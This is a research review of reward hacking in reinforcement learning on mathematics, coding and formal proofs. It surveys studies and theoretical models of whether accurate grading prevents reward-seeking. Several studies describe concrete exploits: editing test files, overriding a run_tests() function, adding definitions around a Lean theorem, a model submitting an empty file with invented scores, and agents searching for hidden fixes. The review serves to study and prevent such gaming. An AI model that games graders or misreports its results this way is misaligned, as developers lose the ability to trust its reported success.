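In Zhang's study, the share of wrong programs did not grow during training, whereas in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the word "python" came to appear in nearly every output. The likely reason is that the mistakes in Zhang's study had no common trigger. On the exercise with the most confirmed errors, all 55 programs were different. A model that learned to write "python" could do so on every sum, but a wrong program that passes one exercise's tests would not help it on the next.

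Untrained versions of the models already made the same kinds of mistake, which the leaky tests let through. Zhang therefore concludes that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests, even though the rewards sometimes favoured wrong code. In 11.9% of the groups in which any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so only wrong programs received positive advantage. Two other small models gave similar results. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer runs.

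Wrong programs that pass the tests meet the definition of reward hacking because they earn reward without doing the task, but they read like honest attempts. A reward-seeking model could exploit them only by predicting which wrong program a particular set of three tests would accept, which is harder than predicting that a file will contain the answers.

### Hacking with tools

Thaman's benchmark gives models tools and realistic opportunities to cheat on tasks such as processing data, investigating logs and tuning slow programs. Every task has an honest solution, but a model can often save effort by skipping a required check or reading a file it is not supposed to use. The system prompt does not mention cheating or monitoring.

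Exploit rates for the 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pre-training as R1-Zero but was then trained mainly on worked examples, and its rate was 0.6%. This comparison is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to the difference, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways. It is weak evidence about mathematics in particular, because R1-Zero's training also included coding and logic problems.

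Thaman then made the environments harder to exploit, for example by putting the grader's files out of the models' reach. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies that it went from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success did not suffer, so most of the exploits depended on access that the tasks did not need. The drop doesn't show that the models became less inclined to cheat.

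In 72% of the exploit episodes, the model gave an explicit reason for the exploit, often presenting it as ordinary problem-solving. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the checking program, found that the program would not open the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented scores. It described this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available. That run clearly involved reasoning about the grader, unlike the mistakes in Zhang's exercises.

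Opportunity alone often isn't enough to produce reward hacking. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to produce it on purpose using about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, and included hints that could in principle let a model work out each one. It trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, under many settings. Unless the prompt told them to look for hacks, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the exploitable grader's reward and a secure grader's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. The gap also overstated the amount of hacking, because much of it came from genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker tests missed.

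The rate of hacking varied widely between models. EleutherAI fine-tuned four models on 371 examples of hacks and tested them on kinds of loophole they had not seen. When not asked to hack, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the loopholes and Qwen 3 32B fewer than 5%. When asked, each exploited about 35%. So Qwen could find the loopholes about as well as GPT-OSS but seldom used them unprompted. If a Qwen model does not hack in a mathematics run, the reason may be its low tendency to hack unprompted as much as the quality of the grader.

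Gui's study of more recent models looks less reassuring. Gui gave the models 20 difficult tasks from large software projects, with no network access, no permission to change files and no trace of the later fixes in the project's history. Nearly every model still searched for the fix on at least some tasks. The models usually began with honest work and searched the project's history when they got stuck, and some went on to search the rest of the computer. Gui suspects that they learned this in training environments that had leaked the answers, but the study did not examine their training. The results show that a model can keep looking for the answer when it isn't available, and a rate based on successful hacks would miss those attempts.

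### Formal proofs and the programs around them

The clearest natural cases of reward hacking in mathematics come from formal proof, the part that would seem to be graded most accurately. A program checks every step of a formal proof, so a flawed derivation cannot earn reward just by reaching the right conclusion.

Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe how the proof language Lean checks proofs from untrusted sources. A small trusted core, called the kernel, checks only the finished proof, in a low-level form, so it does not matter how a model found the proof.

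A training run depends on more software than the kernel. The model writes text that looks like computer code, and other parts of Lean turn it into the form that the kernel reads. The developer's programs then have to confirm that the model proved the theorem it was given and left no step unproved. A mistake in any of this software can lead to a reward for a false proof, even when the kernel works correctly.

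The kernel itself has had errors. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after they received the bug report, according to the official account quoted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces a different false proof to a fault outside the kernel, in a basic function for handling text. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the fault with the help of an AI model while testing a method of code review.

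Neither of those cases arose in training. The Chinese company Meituan describes one that did in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), its report on a 560-billion-parameter model for formal proof. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of training problems that the model appeared to solve jumped. The developers found that their grader, based on existing open-source tools, checked only that the submission compiled and that the wording of the target theorem had not changed.

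The model could edit everything else in the submission. It could therefore leave the theorem's wording alone and add commands or definitions around it that made the task trivial. It is as if a model asked for the sum of the divisors of 28 could first redefine "divisor". The developers wrote a stricter check that analyses the structure of the whole submission, and restarted training from step 80 with the repaired reward. They then had the hacking model and the retrained model each attempt 1,024 training problems:

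| Checks passed | Hacking model, step 100 | Retrained model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Also keeps the theorem's wording | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Also passes the repaired check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The old checks accepted 999 proofs from the hacking model and 702 from the retrained model. The repaired check rejected 713 (71%) of the hacking model's proofs and 203 of the retrained model's. This left the hacking model with fewer valid proofs, 286 against 499, so hacking seems to have displaced real proving, as it did in Countdown-Code. The problem remained in the retrained model, which had restarted from a point where the surge was already under way. Its 16 steps of retraining may not have been enough to remove what it had learned.

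This case matters for the argument from grader errors because nobody planted the loophole and the model was large. A rule-based check of mathematical work went from plausible to badly wrong within a few dozen training steps. The reported figures do not show whether the model reasoned about the grader or picked up an editing habit that happened to raise its reward.

In a smaller case, DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B sometimes exploited a fault in the software around Lean's kernel, according to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026). The fault let a proof with a missing step compile without the usual warning. Vamshi and Yang tested the model on 659 problems from the Putnam, a university competition, and had Lean list the assumptions behind every proof that compiled. They removed any proof that relied on the special assumption that stands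 in for a missing step.

With 32 attempts per problem, the model appeared to solve 13 problems but actually solved 9. With 128 attempts, it appeared to solve 18 but actually solved 10. The extra attempts added five apparent solutions but only one real one. Vamshi and Yang also tried a tree search, which uses the compiler's verdicts to choose which lines of proof to pursue. It appeared to solve 27 problems at the smaller budget and 44 at the larger, but the audit reduced these counts to 16 and 25.

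They do not blame the search for the false proofs, and the proportions support that view, since the audit removed a little over 40% of the solutions at the larger budget with either method. Two other proof models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Kimina model, produced no accepted proofs of this kind. These figures come from testing a finished model, so they do not show how much reward the model had received from the fault during training.

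When Lean users discussed the DeepSeek case, GasStationManager (2025) argued in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that a model will find any flaw in a proof checker if it explores enough. The evidence is mixed because two models were unaffected, but LongCat-Flash-Prover fits the prediction well.

Developers can close many of these gaps. Lean's reference manual warns that the code in a submission can do anything when it runs, including compromising the computer that checks it. For high-risk uses, such as those involving "unaligned AI", the manual recommends building the proof in an isolated environment and checking the exported result outside it. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the manual's recommended tool guarantees that the submission proves the same statement as the original, uses only permitted assumptions and passes the kernel. The false proofs from DeepSeek's model would fail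 the check for permitted assumptions. LongCat-Flash-Prover's tricks should also fail one of the checks, since the model had to change the problem's context or add to it.

Even that tool cannot check whether someone translated the theorem into Lean correctly, and the audit of ProofNet found that such mistakes were common. But it leaves much less for a model to manipulate. Grading a formal proof resembles grading code if the model can edit the proof's context, but it is closer to comparing a number with an answer key if the statement is fixed and the checker is isolated.

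### Rates for one model in both subjects

The best comparison would measure natural hacking by the same model in mathematics and coding, with similar difficulty, prompts and detection. A search found no study or system card that does this, though a longer search might. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists hacking rates for impossible coding problems and computer-use tasks but none for mathematics. Wang and colleagues come closest. They used the same model family in both subjects, but they planted the loopholes and trained the models to exploit them. Khalifa and colleagues say that natural reward hacking in mathematical reasoning remains unstudied. They evidently mean informal mathematics, since LongCat-Flash-Prover is an example of natural reward hacking in formal proof.

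In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four open models before and after reinforcement learning, in three coding settings and five non-coding ones, such as customer service and sales. Exploit rates rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

None of the five non-coding settings was mathematics. All the models had trained on both mathematics and coding, so we can't tell from the result which subject raised the hacking rates. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the rates rose more in coding settings because many of the training environments were coding environments. Greater ability may also have contributed, since the models before reinforcement learning sometimes got stuck too early in the harder settings to have a chance to hack.

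None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would train one copy of a model only on mathematics with checked answers and another only on coding, then give both the Countdown-Code puzzles with editable files. If the mathematics copy hacked as much as the coding copy, the low rates in ordinary mathematics would reflect a lack of opportunity. If it hacked less, training on mathematics might leave models less inclined to hack than training on coding does.

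The table gives the main rates with the conditions behind them. The conditions differ too much for the rates to form a ranking.

| Study | Domain | Opportunity | Rate | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Accuracy to Robustness* | Final answers in mathematics | Gaps in a rule-based comparison | About 1% of accepted answers wrong | Counts checker errors on a fixed set of answers, not hacking |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Arithmetic with code files | Editable puzzle and test | 2 of 8 models learned to hack; up to 96.3% after fine-tuning on data with 1.2% hacks | Small models; one simple puzzle |
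| Zhang | Short Python exercises | Too few tests | 8.82% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests; about half of those were wrong | Honest-looking errors; 400 steps |
| Thaman | Tasks with tools | Readable grader files, skippable steps | 0% to 13.9% of runs | Counts exploits even when the answer is right |
| EleutherAI | Coding problems | 26 planted kinds of loophole | Very slow growth unless prompted | Many apparent hacks were bugs |
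| *LongCat-Flash-Prover* | Formal proof | Editable context around the theorem | 71% of proofs accepted by the old checks failed the repaired one | One run, measured after the surge |
| Vamshi and Yang | Formal proof | Fault outside the kernel | 4 of 13 and 8 of 18 solved problems removed | One affected model, tested after training |

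## Whether reward-seeking can grow when the grader makes no errors

Most of the hacking described so far depended on a grader that accepted work it should have rejected. A perfect grader would leave nothing to hack, but a model might still come to reason about it and aim for its approval. The argument that accurate grading prevents this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a grader rewards exactly the correct outputs, a reward-seeking model and a task-directed model earn the same reward.
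2. Training favours one motive over another only if that motive earns more reward.
3. Training with an accurate grader therefore does not favour reward-seeking.

The conclusion does not imply that training removes existing reward-seeking. A model that reasoned about its grader in 5% of attempts before training could continue to do so afterwards, since training selects against a habit only if it leads to lower reward.

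### Equal reward requires equal success

An accurate grader rewards only correct answers, but some ways of thinking can produce correct answers more often than others. Suppose a model makes 200 attempts at a set of problems. In 100 of them it considers how the grader will mark its answer, and it gets 60 right. In the other 100 it doesn't, and it gets 50 right. The grader makes no errors, yet the model earns 0.1 more reward per attempt on average when it reasons about the grader. Because of this difference, called the skill gap, the update will make reasoning about the grader more common.

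The premise of equal reward therefore holds only if both kinds of attempt succeed equally often. Comparisons between two models "of equal ability" assume this. Whether it is true of a real model is an empirical question that accurate grading does not settle.

### What training selects besides reward

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model helps assess the premise that only reward matters. In this model, training strengthens whatever patterns led to rewarded behaviour. To predict whether a motive will spread, one works out what an AI with that motive would do, then traces the consequences through a causal graph to see whether they increase the motive's influence.

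Models with very different motives can do equally well by this standard. A reward-seeker does well, and so does a schemer, which has a different long-term goal and earns reward so that its developers will deploy it. A model with a patchwork of narrow habits can also do well, if each habit produces the right behaviour in its own setting. When the grader is accurate, a model with the motive its developers intended does equally well.

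Mallen and Shlegeris use "implicit priors" to mean the factors, other than reinforcement of behaviour, that determine which motives a model develops. These include what the model learned from text before reinforcement learning, how simply a network can represent a motive, and how much reasoning the motive requires. Narrow habits are faster to act on because the model doesn't first have to work out what would earn reward. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may reinforce a single, widely applicable goal in more circumstances than a narrow one. It also argues that reward is not the only such goal. A model that wanted to influence its developers' future systems would have equally good reason to solve its training problems.

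### A model that never represents reward

A model may also earn high reward without having any concept of reward, as Apollo Research notes, citing Turner (2022). Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and is not, in general, what a trained model aims at. If an agent gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it was probably attending to the rubbish and the bin, so training strengthens habits involving those. Training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent was already having them.

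Turner also answers the objection that training selects for reward and should therefore produce models that seek it. Training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. In mathematics with an accurate grader, finding the right answer always accompanies reward, so training selects just as strongly for finding right answers.

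Critics replied that a model that understands the world well would earn more reward by choosing whatever it expected to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. This argument also relies on grader errors, so Turner's position is strongest when the grader is accurate.

Turner's original examples were agents with no reason to think about reward early in training. But a language model has already been trained on text about exams, graders and reinforcement learning. In a 2025 addition, Turner conceded that such models could think about reward early in training and called the question empirical.

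How often the model reasons about the grader then matters a good deal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. If one attempt in a million had involved such reasoning, the run would have contained about five examples, too few to teach the model much. At one in a hundred, it would have contained about 53,000. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a threshold in an artificial world where a model could learn to switch strategy after failures. The model adopted the new action only if enough groups of attempts were likely to contain a success that used it. Below the threshold, the model kept its old habits. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on luck, so a single run could mislead in either direction.

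### Equal reward can still change the mix

Training may change the relative frequency of two motives even when they earn the same reward. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) represent a model as a mixture of fixed patterns. Pattern $i$ has weight $w_i$ and expected reward $r_i$, so the model's expected reward is $\sum_i w_i r_i$. Training changes only the weights. They prove that any pattern with less than the highest reward eventually vanishes. Among patterns that tie for the highest reward, whichever starts out more common becomes even more common relative to the others.

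Suppose 80% of a model's attempts at first follow a pattern that always fails, 19% follow one that solves the problem without considering the grader, and 1% follow one that solves it while reasoning about the grader. The two successful patterns earn the same reward, but training reinforces each in proportion to how often the model samples it, so the more common one initially gets 19 times the push. By the time 99% of attempts succeed, the share of successes that involve reasoning about the grader has fallen from 5% to a little under 0.3%. If the two successful patterns' starting shares were swapped, attempts that ignored the grader would shrink as a share of successes instead.

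Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* applies the same mathematics to motives that differ only outside training. In its simulation, "aligned" and "misaligned" ways of thinking lead to success on the training task equally often, but the misaligned one usually leads to failure elsewhere. Runs with different starting mixes had identical success rates throughout training, but the way of thinking that began with the larger share came to dominate. In another simulation, an honest strategy received a reward of 0.8 and a hack received 1, so starting with a mix that favoured honesty only delayed the hack, which took over with enough training. An accurate grader removes the hack's higher reward, so a model's starting motives can have a more lasting effect.

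These results come from equations, and Geodesic warns that the details depend on how the equations represent the model's choices. Under the simpler rule used earlier for flawed solutions, where every rewarded attempt becomes more likely by the same proportion, reasoning about the grader would stay at 5% of successes. Neither rule makes a rare habit common without a difference in reward, but chance can when updates are based on small samples. Geodesic found that runs varied more with small batches and high learning rates.

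### A toy model of the skill gap

*Physics of RL*, an online essay with a mathematical model of how reward-seeking might emerge, begins where the premise of equal reward breaks down. It sorts every attempt into those that reason about reward and those that do not. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt reasons about reward, $a$ the expected reward of such attempts, and $b$ the expected reward of the rest. The model's expected reward is then

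$$R = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

To keep $p$ between 0 and 1, the essay writes it as a sigmoid, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ can be any number. Training moves $z$ in the direction that increases $R$. Since $R$ changes by $a-b$ for each unit of $p$, and $p$ changes by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of $z$,

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(a-b)$$

The factor $a-b$ is the skill gap. Grader errors do not appear in the equation, so they matter only if they raise $a$ or lower $b$. Anything else that does so has the same effect.

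Suppose $p$ starts at 0.01. If the skill gap is 0, then $dz/dt = 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0 = 0$, and the model keeps reasoning about reward in 1% of attempts no matter how long training lasts. If the gap is 0.1, $z$ rises slowly, at a rate of 0.00099, because the model seldom tries the better method. If the gap stays at 0.1, $p$ takes about 510 units of training time to reach 2% and about 1,080 to reach 50%. If $p$ started at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would take roughly ten times as long to reach 50%.

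The gap will not usually stay fixed, because both kinds of attempt improve with practice. The essay calls the speed of improvement "learnability". If $u$ and $v$ are the parameters behind $a$ and $b$, as $z$ is behind $p$, then

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \lambda_a\,p\,a(1-a), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda_b\,(1-p)\,b(1-b)$$

where $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ are the learnabilities. Each skill improves only when the model uses it. At $p = 0.01$, ordinary attempts get 99% of the practice.

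When $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.5$ and both learnabilities equal 1, ordinary attempts reach a success rate of 0.6 after about 1.7 units of time, while $p$ has barely moved from 1%. From then on they do better than attempts that reason about reward, and $p$ begins to fall. A skill gap therefore has to last long enough for training to raise $p$ much. The essay finds that reward-seeking can win in two ways in a single environment (one kind of task with its own way of earning reward). It can start with an advantage that ordinary attempts are slow to match, or it can start level and improve much faster.

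### Why many kinds of task could make a difference

Training on many environments can make the gap last longer. A model that learns to work out what the grader rewards in one environment may do the same in others, which the essay calls "transfer". A trick that works in only one environment does not transfer. The essay defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking prevails.

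Suppose that, in the example above, the habit of reasoning about reward transfers perfectly between environments, but neither skill at that reasoning nor ordinary skill transfers at all. With 1,000 environments, the push on $z$ comes from all 1,000, while ordinary skill in each one improves no faster than before. Reward-seeking wins with more than roughly 1,300 environments if $p$ starts at 1%, or roughly 12,000 if it starts at 0.1%. The exact numbers mean little, but the essay finds the same kind of relation. A rarer habit needs proportionally more diversity, and a plot of the two on logarithmic scales is close to a straight line. If skill at reasoning about reward also transferred, fewer environments would be enough.

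The essay also simulates environments that differ from each other, with more transfer between similar ones. Diversity still increased reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as ordinary skill. Turner had acknowledged a similar possibility in 2022, noting that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward in many tasks but each specialised habit in only a few.

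The essay acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. It assumes that getting better at ordinary attempts does not improve attempts that reason about reward, or the reverse; that transfers from different environments are additive; that every attempt either reasons about reward or doesn't; and that a single number represents the tendency to do so. The first assumption probably matters most, because a model that learns algebra can use it whether or not it is reasoning about reward. According to the essay, reward-seeking would emerge more easily if skill learned in ordinary attempts improved the attempts that reason about reward, but skill learned in those attempts did not improve ordinary ones.

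A commenter on the essay thinks that its model should account for the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. If reward-seeking relies on the ordinary skill in each environment and adds little to it, training would improve that skill rather than reinforce the extra reasoning. The same commenter notes that an ability such as arithmetic can be useful in many environments without being reward-seeking. Another commenter objects that the essay conflates two distinctions: whether a model plans ahead, and whether it treats the grading process as something it can affect. A model could plan carefully to meet a fixed standard without considering how to change the standard or the process behind it.

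These objections do not change the equation for $z$, but they weaken the case that diversity will favour reward-seeking in practice. The essay itself presents the effect as a hypothesis. It proposes tests on small language models, first in single environments and then in several together, in which researchers can set the skill gap and increase how often the models initially reason about reward.

### Where a skill gap could come from in mathematics

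The most obvious possible source is the form of the answer. AIME answers are always whole numbers. Suppose half of a model's attempts at an AIME problem end in a wrong answer, and two in five of those wrong answers are fractions. A model that takes into account what the grader accepts will identify these fractions as wrong. If it then corrects half of them, its success rate rises from 50% to 60%, a skill gap of 0.1, even though the grader has made no mistakes.

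That gap may not last, because distrusting fractions can become a habit, just as preferring radians can. Ordinary attempts would then catch up, as they did in the worked example.

Guessing when stuck gives reward-seeking a smaller advantage. In the earlier illustration, random guesses on the unsolved problems earned 0.4 extra rewards per 1,000 problems, a gap of 0.0004. With that gap, reward-seeking would take about 270,000 units of time to go from 1% to 50%, compared with 1,080 at a gap of 0.1. A model that can partly recall the answers can gain more from guessing.

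A more general habit, considering what a marker would look for, could matter more. It may lead a model to reread the question, notice that the answer should be a radius and not a diameter, or check the arithmetic again. The habit could also help with code, essays and games, so success in any of them would reinforce it. OpenAI reports that reasoning about grading and oversight increased across safety tests, capability tests and games while some of its models were being trained, which would fit a habit that carries over between tasks.

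There are also good reasons to expect no gap in mathematics. If the grader rewards only the right answer, a model that works out what the grader rewards still has to solve the problem, and knowing about the grader doesn't help it do that. Reasoning about the grader also uses tokens. A 200-token remark about grading takes up 2.5% of an attempt limited to 8,000 tokens, and some training setups penalise length directly. *Physics of RL* leaves such penalties aside when it assumes that a capable reward-seeker will always score well.

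If reasoning about reward hurt performance more than it helped, the skill gap would be negative and training would select against it. But training would remove a rare habit slowly, for the same reason that it is slow to spread one. With a gap of −0.01, a habit that appears in 1% of attempts would take about 10,000 units of time to fall to 0.5%.

The effect of diversity should also be weaker in mathematics than in a mixture of subjects. A model can use the same algebra and the same habit of checking its work on both geometry and counting problems, so ordinary skill transfers well between them. The reward rule is also the same for every problem. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a few motives may be enough for a model trained on only a few kinds of reward function, and in mathematics the aim of finding the right answer works for every problem.

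### Predictions for training on mathematics alone

If the grader is accurate and the run contains nothing but mathematics, the different views make these predictions:

| View | What happens to reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|
| The argument from equal reward | It stays about as common as it was before training |
| Turner | Mathematical habits grow; thoughts about reward grow only if they already occur in successful attempts |
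| Mallen and Shlegeris | It depends on the starting model, because several motives earn the same reward |
| Barzdukas and colleagues; Geodesic | At equal reward, it becomes rarer if it starts out rare and more common if it starts out common |
| *Physics of RL* | It grows if it gives a lasting skill gap, and more readily if other kinds of task join the run |

If reasoning about the grader became much more common during a run with accurate grading, that would be strong evidence against the argument from equal reward. But it would not show that the model had started seeking reward, because the model might still be aiming for the right answer and have learned that thinking about a grader helps it find mistakes.

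If such reasoning stayed rare, the result would be harder to interpret, because there might be no skill gap, or the model might have tried the reasoning too rarely for training to affect it. Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring the skill gap before training. Simply comparing attempts with and without the reasoning could mislead them, because a model may think about the grader mostly when it is stuck, and those attempts would then fail more often even if the reasoning helped. A fairer test would add a remark about the grader to some unfinished attempts and an unrelated remark of the same length to others, then compare how often the model went on to find the right answer.

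## Experiments that reward only correct solutions

In 2025, researchers tested whether a model could learn to reward hack from training that contained no reward hacks. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini short programming problems, each with a few test cases in the prompt, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected the answer 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test. A program can pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

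### Honest solutions written under a prompt to hack

The researchers first added an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the wrong ones, and a warning that the model would otherwise get no reward. Under this prompt, GPT-4o-mini hacked in 28% of its solutions. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones, and had a language model look for remaining hacks. They then searched the set by hand and removed two or three hacks the language model had missed. None of the 146 solutions left special-cased a test.

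The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, including the reasoning before each program. They trained one copy with the instruction to hack still in the prompt and the other with the instruction removed, as if the model had reasoned that way unprompted. They call removing the instruction re-contextualization. They then tested both copies on new problems of the same kind.

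The copy trained with the instruction hacked less than before, while the copy trained without it hacked significantly more, although it had seen only honest solutions. It hacked nearly as often as a copy trained entirely on hacks with the instruction. One critic objected to this comparison because a model that sees hacks only alongside an instruction to hack may learn to hack only when told to. The increase over the original model doesn't depend on that comparison.

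### What the reasoning contributed

The final programs were honest, but the reasoning before them was often about the tests. It included a reference to a test case in 50% of the solutions, a stated intention to pass the tests in 32%, and a recognition that a test was wrong in 20%. In the problem about the smallest number, the model recognized that the expected answer was wrong, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the correct program. Most of the reasoning was less suspicious. One of the researchers reviewed a random sample of ten solutions and judged the reasoning suspicious in two, borderline in one and innocent in seven.

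The researchers think this happened because training strengthened the reasoning as well as the program. Fine-tuning makes all the text of a solution more likely, including any thought about working around a test. On a new problem, the model is then more likely to think about the tests, and sometimes it tries to work around them.

Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that shows no sign of it. This usually happens only when the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it share a starting point. The researchers therefore trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often from the start. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation. It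 may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

The results for the GPT-4.1 models suggest that training on honest programs makes a model hack less, while training on reasoning about tests makes it consider hacking more often. A model that seldom hacks has little to learn from the honest programs, so the reasoning can have the larger effect. Training a copy on the programs without the reasoning would test this explanation. The researchers agreed that this test would be informative but had not run it.

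Turner, who had suggested that accurate labels might still produce bad habits, sees the result as support for the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A critic replied that the experiment supports only the weaker claim that training on a line of reasoning makes it more common. That claim could be true even if reward does not strengthen the computation that produced the text.

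### The change of prompt

The main reason for caution is that ordinary reinforcement learning does not change the prompt between generating solutions and training on them. Suppose that without the instruction, GPT-4o-mini would state an intention to pass the tests in 5% of its solutions. Fine-tuning it on a set where 32% of solutions do so pushes it towards 32%. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts at the prompt it received. If the intention appears in 5% of all attempts and 5% of successful ones, rewarding success does not push the model to state it more often. It would do so only if attempts that reason about the tests succeeded more often than the rest.

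The experiment therefore shows what can happen once reasoning about tests has become common, but not whether accurate grading would make it common. The researchers say their change of prompt is almost certainly not why current models reward hack.

The experiment also differed from the case of mathematics in using supervised fine-tuning on a small set of examples, and the researchers confirmed the effect only on these coding problems and a multiple-choice version of them. Every prompt also showed the model a faulty test, whereas a mathematics problem normally shows no part of the grader. A closer equivalent would be to ask for the sum of the divisors of 28, show the model an answer key that wrongly lists 28, and reward only 56. The model might then write that 28 seems to be the expected answer before giving the correct one, and training would make that remark more likely too.

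### Training with the loophole closed

Several studies of reward hacking include a run in which the researchers closed the loophole. These runs are closer to ordinary training because they use reinforcement learning without a change of prompt. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode programming exercises. In the exploitable version, the prompt named the function that would evaluate the program, `run_tests()`, and the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

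Every copy trained with the loophole open found it, usually after 80 to 100 steps. After training, these copies hacked in about 79% of their solutions, and in another 14% they replaced the tests but also solved the problem. Copies trained with the loophole closed hacked about 0% of the time when tested on problems where it was open. The untrained model's rate was also about 0%, so training on properly graded programs did not raise it.

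This null result is clear, but it doesn't rule out the effect found in GPT-4o-mini. The untrained Qwen model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its solutions. When the loophole was closed, the prompt did not mention an evaluation function, so the model had little reason to think about one. The researchers had also turned off the model's written reasoning to save money, so there was no reasoning about tests for training to strengthen.

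*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extended the work to three tasks, with ten runs in each setting and written reasoning still off. One task was to answer patients' medical questions. In the exploitable version, half of the questions suggested a wrong diagnosis, and the grader gave half credit for agreeing with it. The best interventions reduced this agreement by 22 to 23 points compared with unmonitored training, to about the rate of the run without the loophole. The paper also reports that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, so closing the loophole probably left the rate near that level too.

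The third task was to write short biographies. Language models counted the factual claims in each one, checked them against Wikipedia and rated the writing. The only difference between the two versions was that the exploitable one gave double weight to detail, measured by the number of claims. These are the average scores on new biographies:

| Score | Before training | Equal weights | Double weight on detail |
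|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

The model filled its biographies with invented dates and places when detail counted twice as much as accuracy in the reward, but it became more accurate than it had been before training when the two counted equally. Language models did the grading in both versions and can make mistakes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of accurate grading. But it shows that an imperfect grader need not lead to hacking if accuracy counts for enough of the reward.

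The comparison closest to mathematics uses the arithmetic puzzles with editable files from Countdown-Code. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on worked examples, 10% of which were hacks. When they trained it with a reward that depended on a test file it could edit, more than 96% of its outputs were hacks. They also trained a copy on the true reward, which came from running the model's solution against the original test file.

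The copy trained on the true reward solved at least about 60% of the puzzles. A solved puzzle does not count as a hack, so at most about 40% of that copy's outputs could have been hacks. Accurate grading therefore prevented the near-total hacking seen in the other run, even though the model had already seen examples of how to cheat. But the test used the same kind of puzzle as the training, where editing the file had never earned reward, so it does not show what the model would do in a new setting with a new loophole.

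### Removing hacks from the update

Excluding hacks from training is not the same as grading accurately. In one version of their coding task, Wong and colleagues left the loophole open but used the real tests to identify every successful hack and remove it from the update. Hacking still took over in four of the ten runs.

The researchers trace this to programs that replaced the tests but also solved the problem. Because these programs were correct, they did not count as hacks and stayed in the update with full reward. Failed attempts to hack also stayed in. The model therefore replaced the tests more often, including on problems it could not solve.

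For example, suppose that six of the 16 attempts in a group replace the tests, and that one of these is correct and five are successful hacks. The other ten leave the tests alone, and three of those are correct. If we ignore the small reward for code that compiles, an accurate grader gives 1 to the four correct programs and 0 to the other twelve. Each correct program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The advantages of the six programs that replace the tests add up to about −1.15, so the update discourages replacing the tests.

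If we remove the five hacks instead, 11 attempts remain and four are correct. Each correct program gets about +1.32 and each wrong one about −0.76. The only remaining program that replaces the tests is correct, so the total for replacing the tests is +1.32, and the total for leaving them alone is −1.32. Removing the hacks has made replacing the tests look more successful than it was, so the update now encourages it.

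As in the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the correct solutions showed a habit that could lead to hacking. Two of the objections to that experiment don't apply here, because this one used reinforcement learning and the model trained on the prompt it had answered. But the effect depends on leaving the hacks out of the update, whereas an accurate grader would have marked them wrong. In *Steering RL Training*, where the runs were half as long, removing all hacks left a final hacking rate of 0.9%, while penalising them kept the rate at about 0%.

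### Models before and after reasoning training

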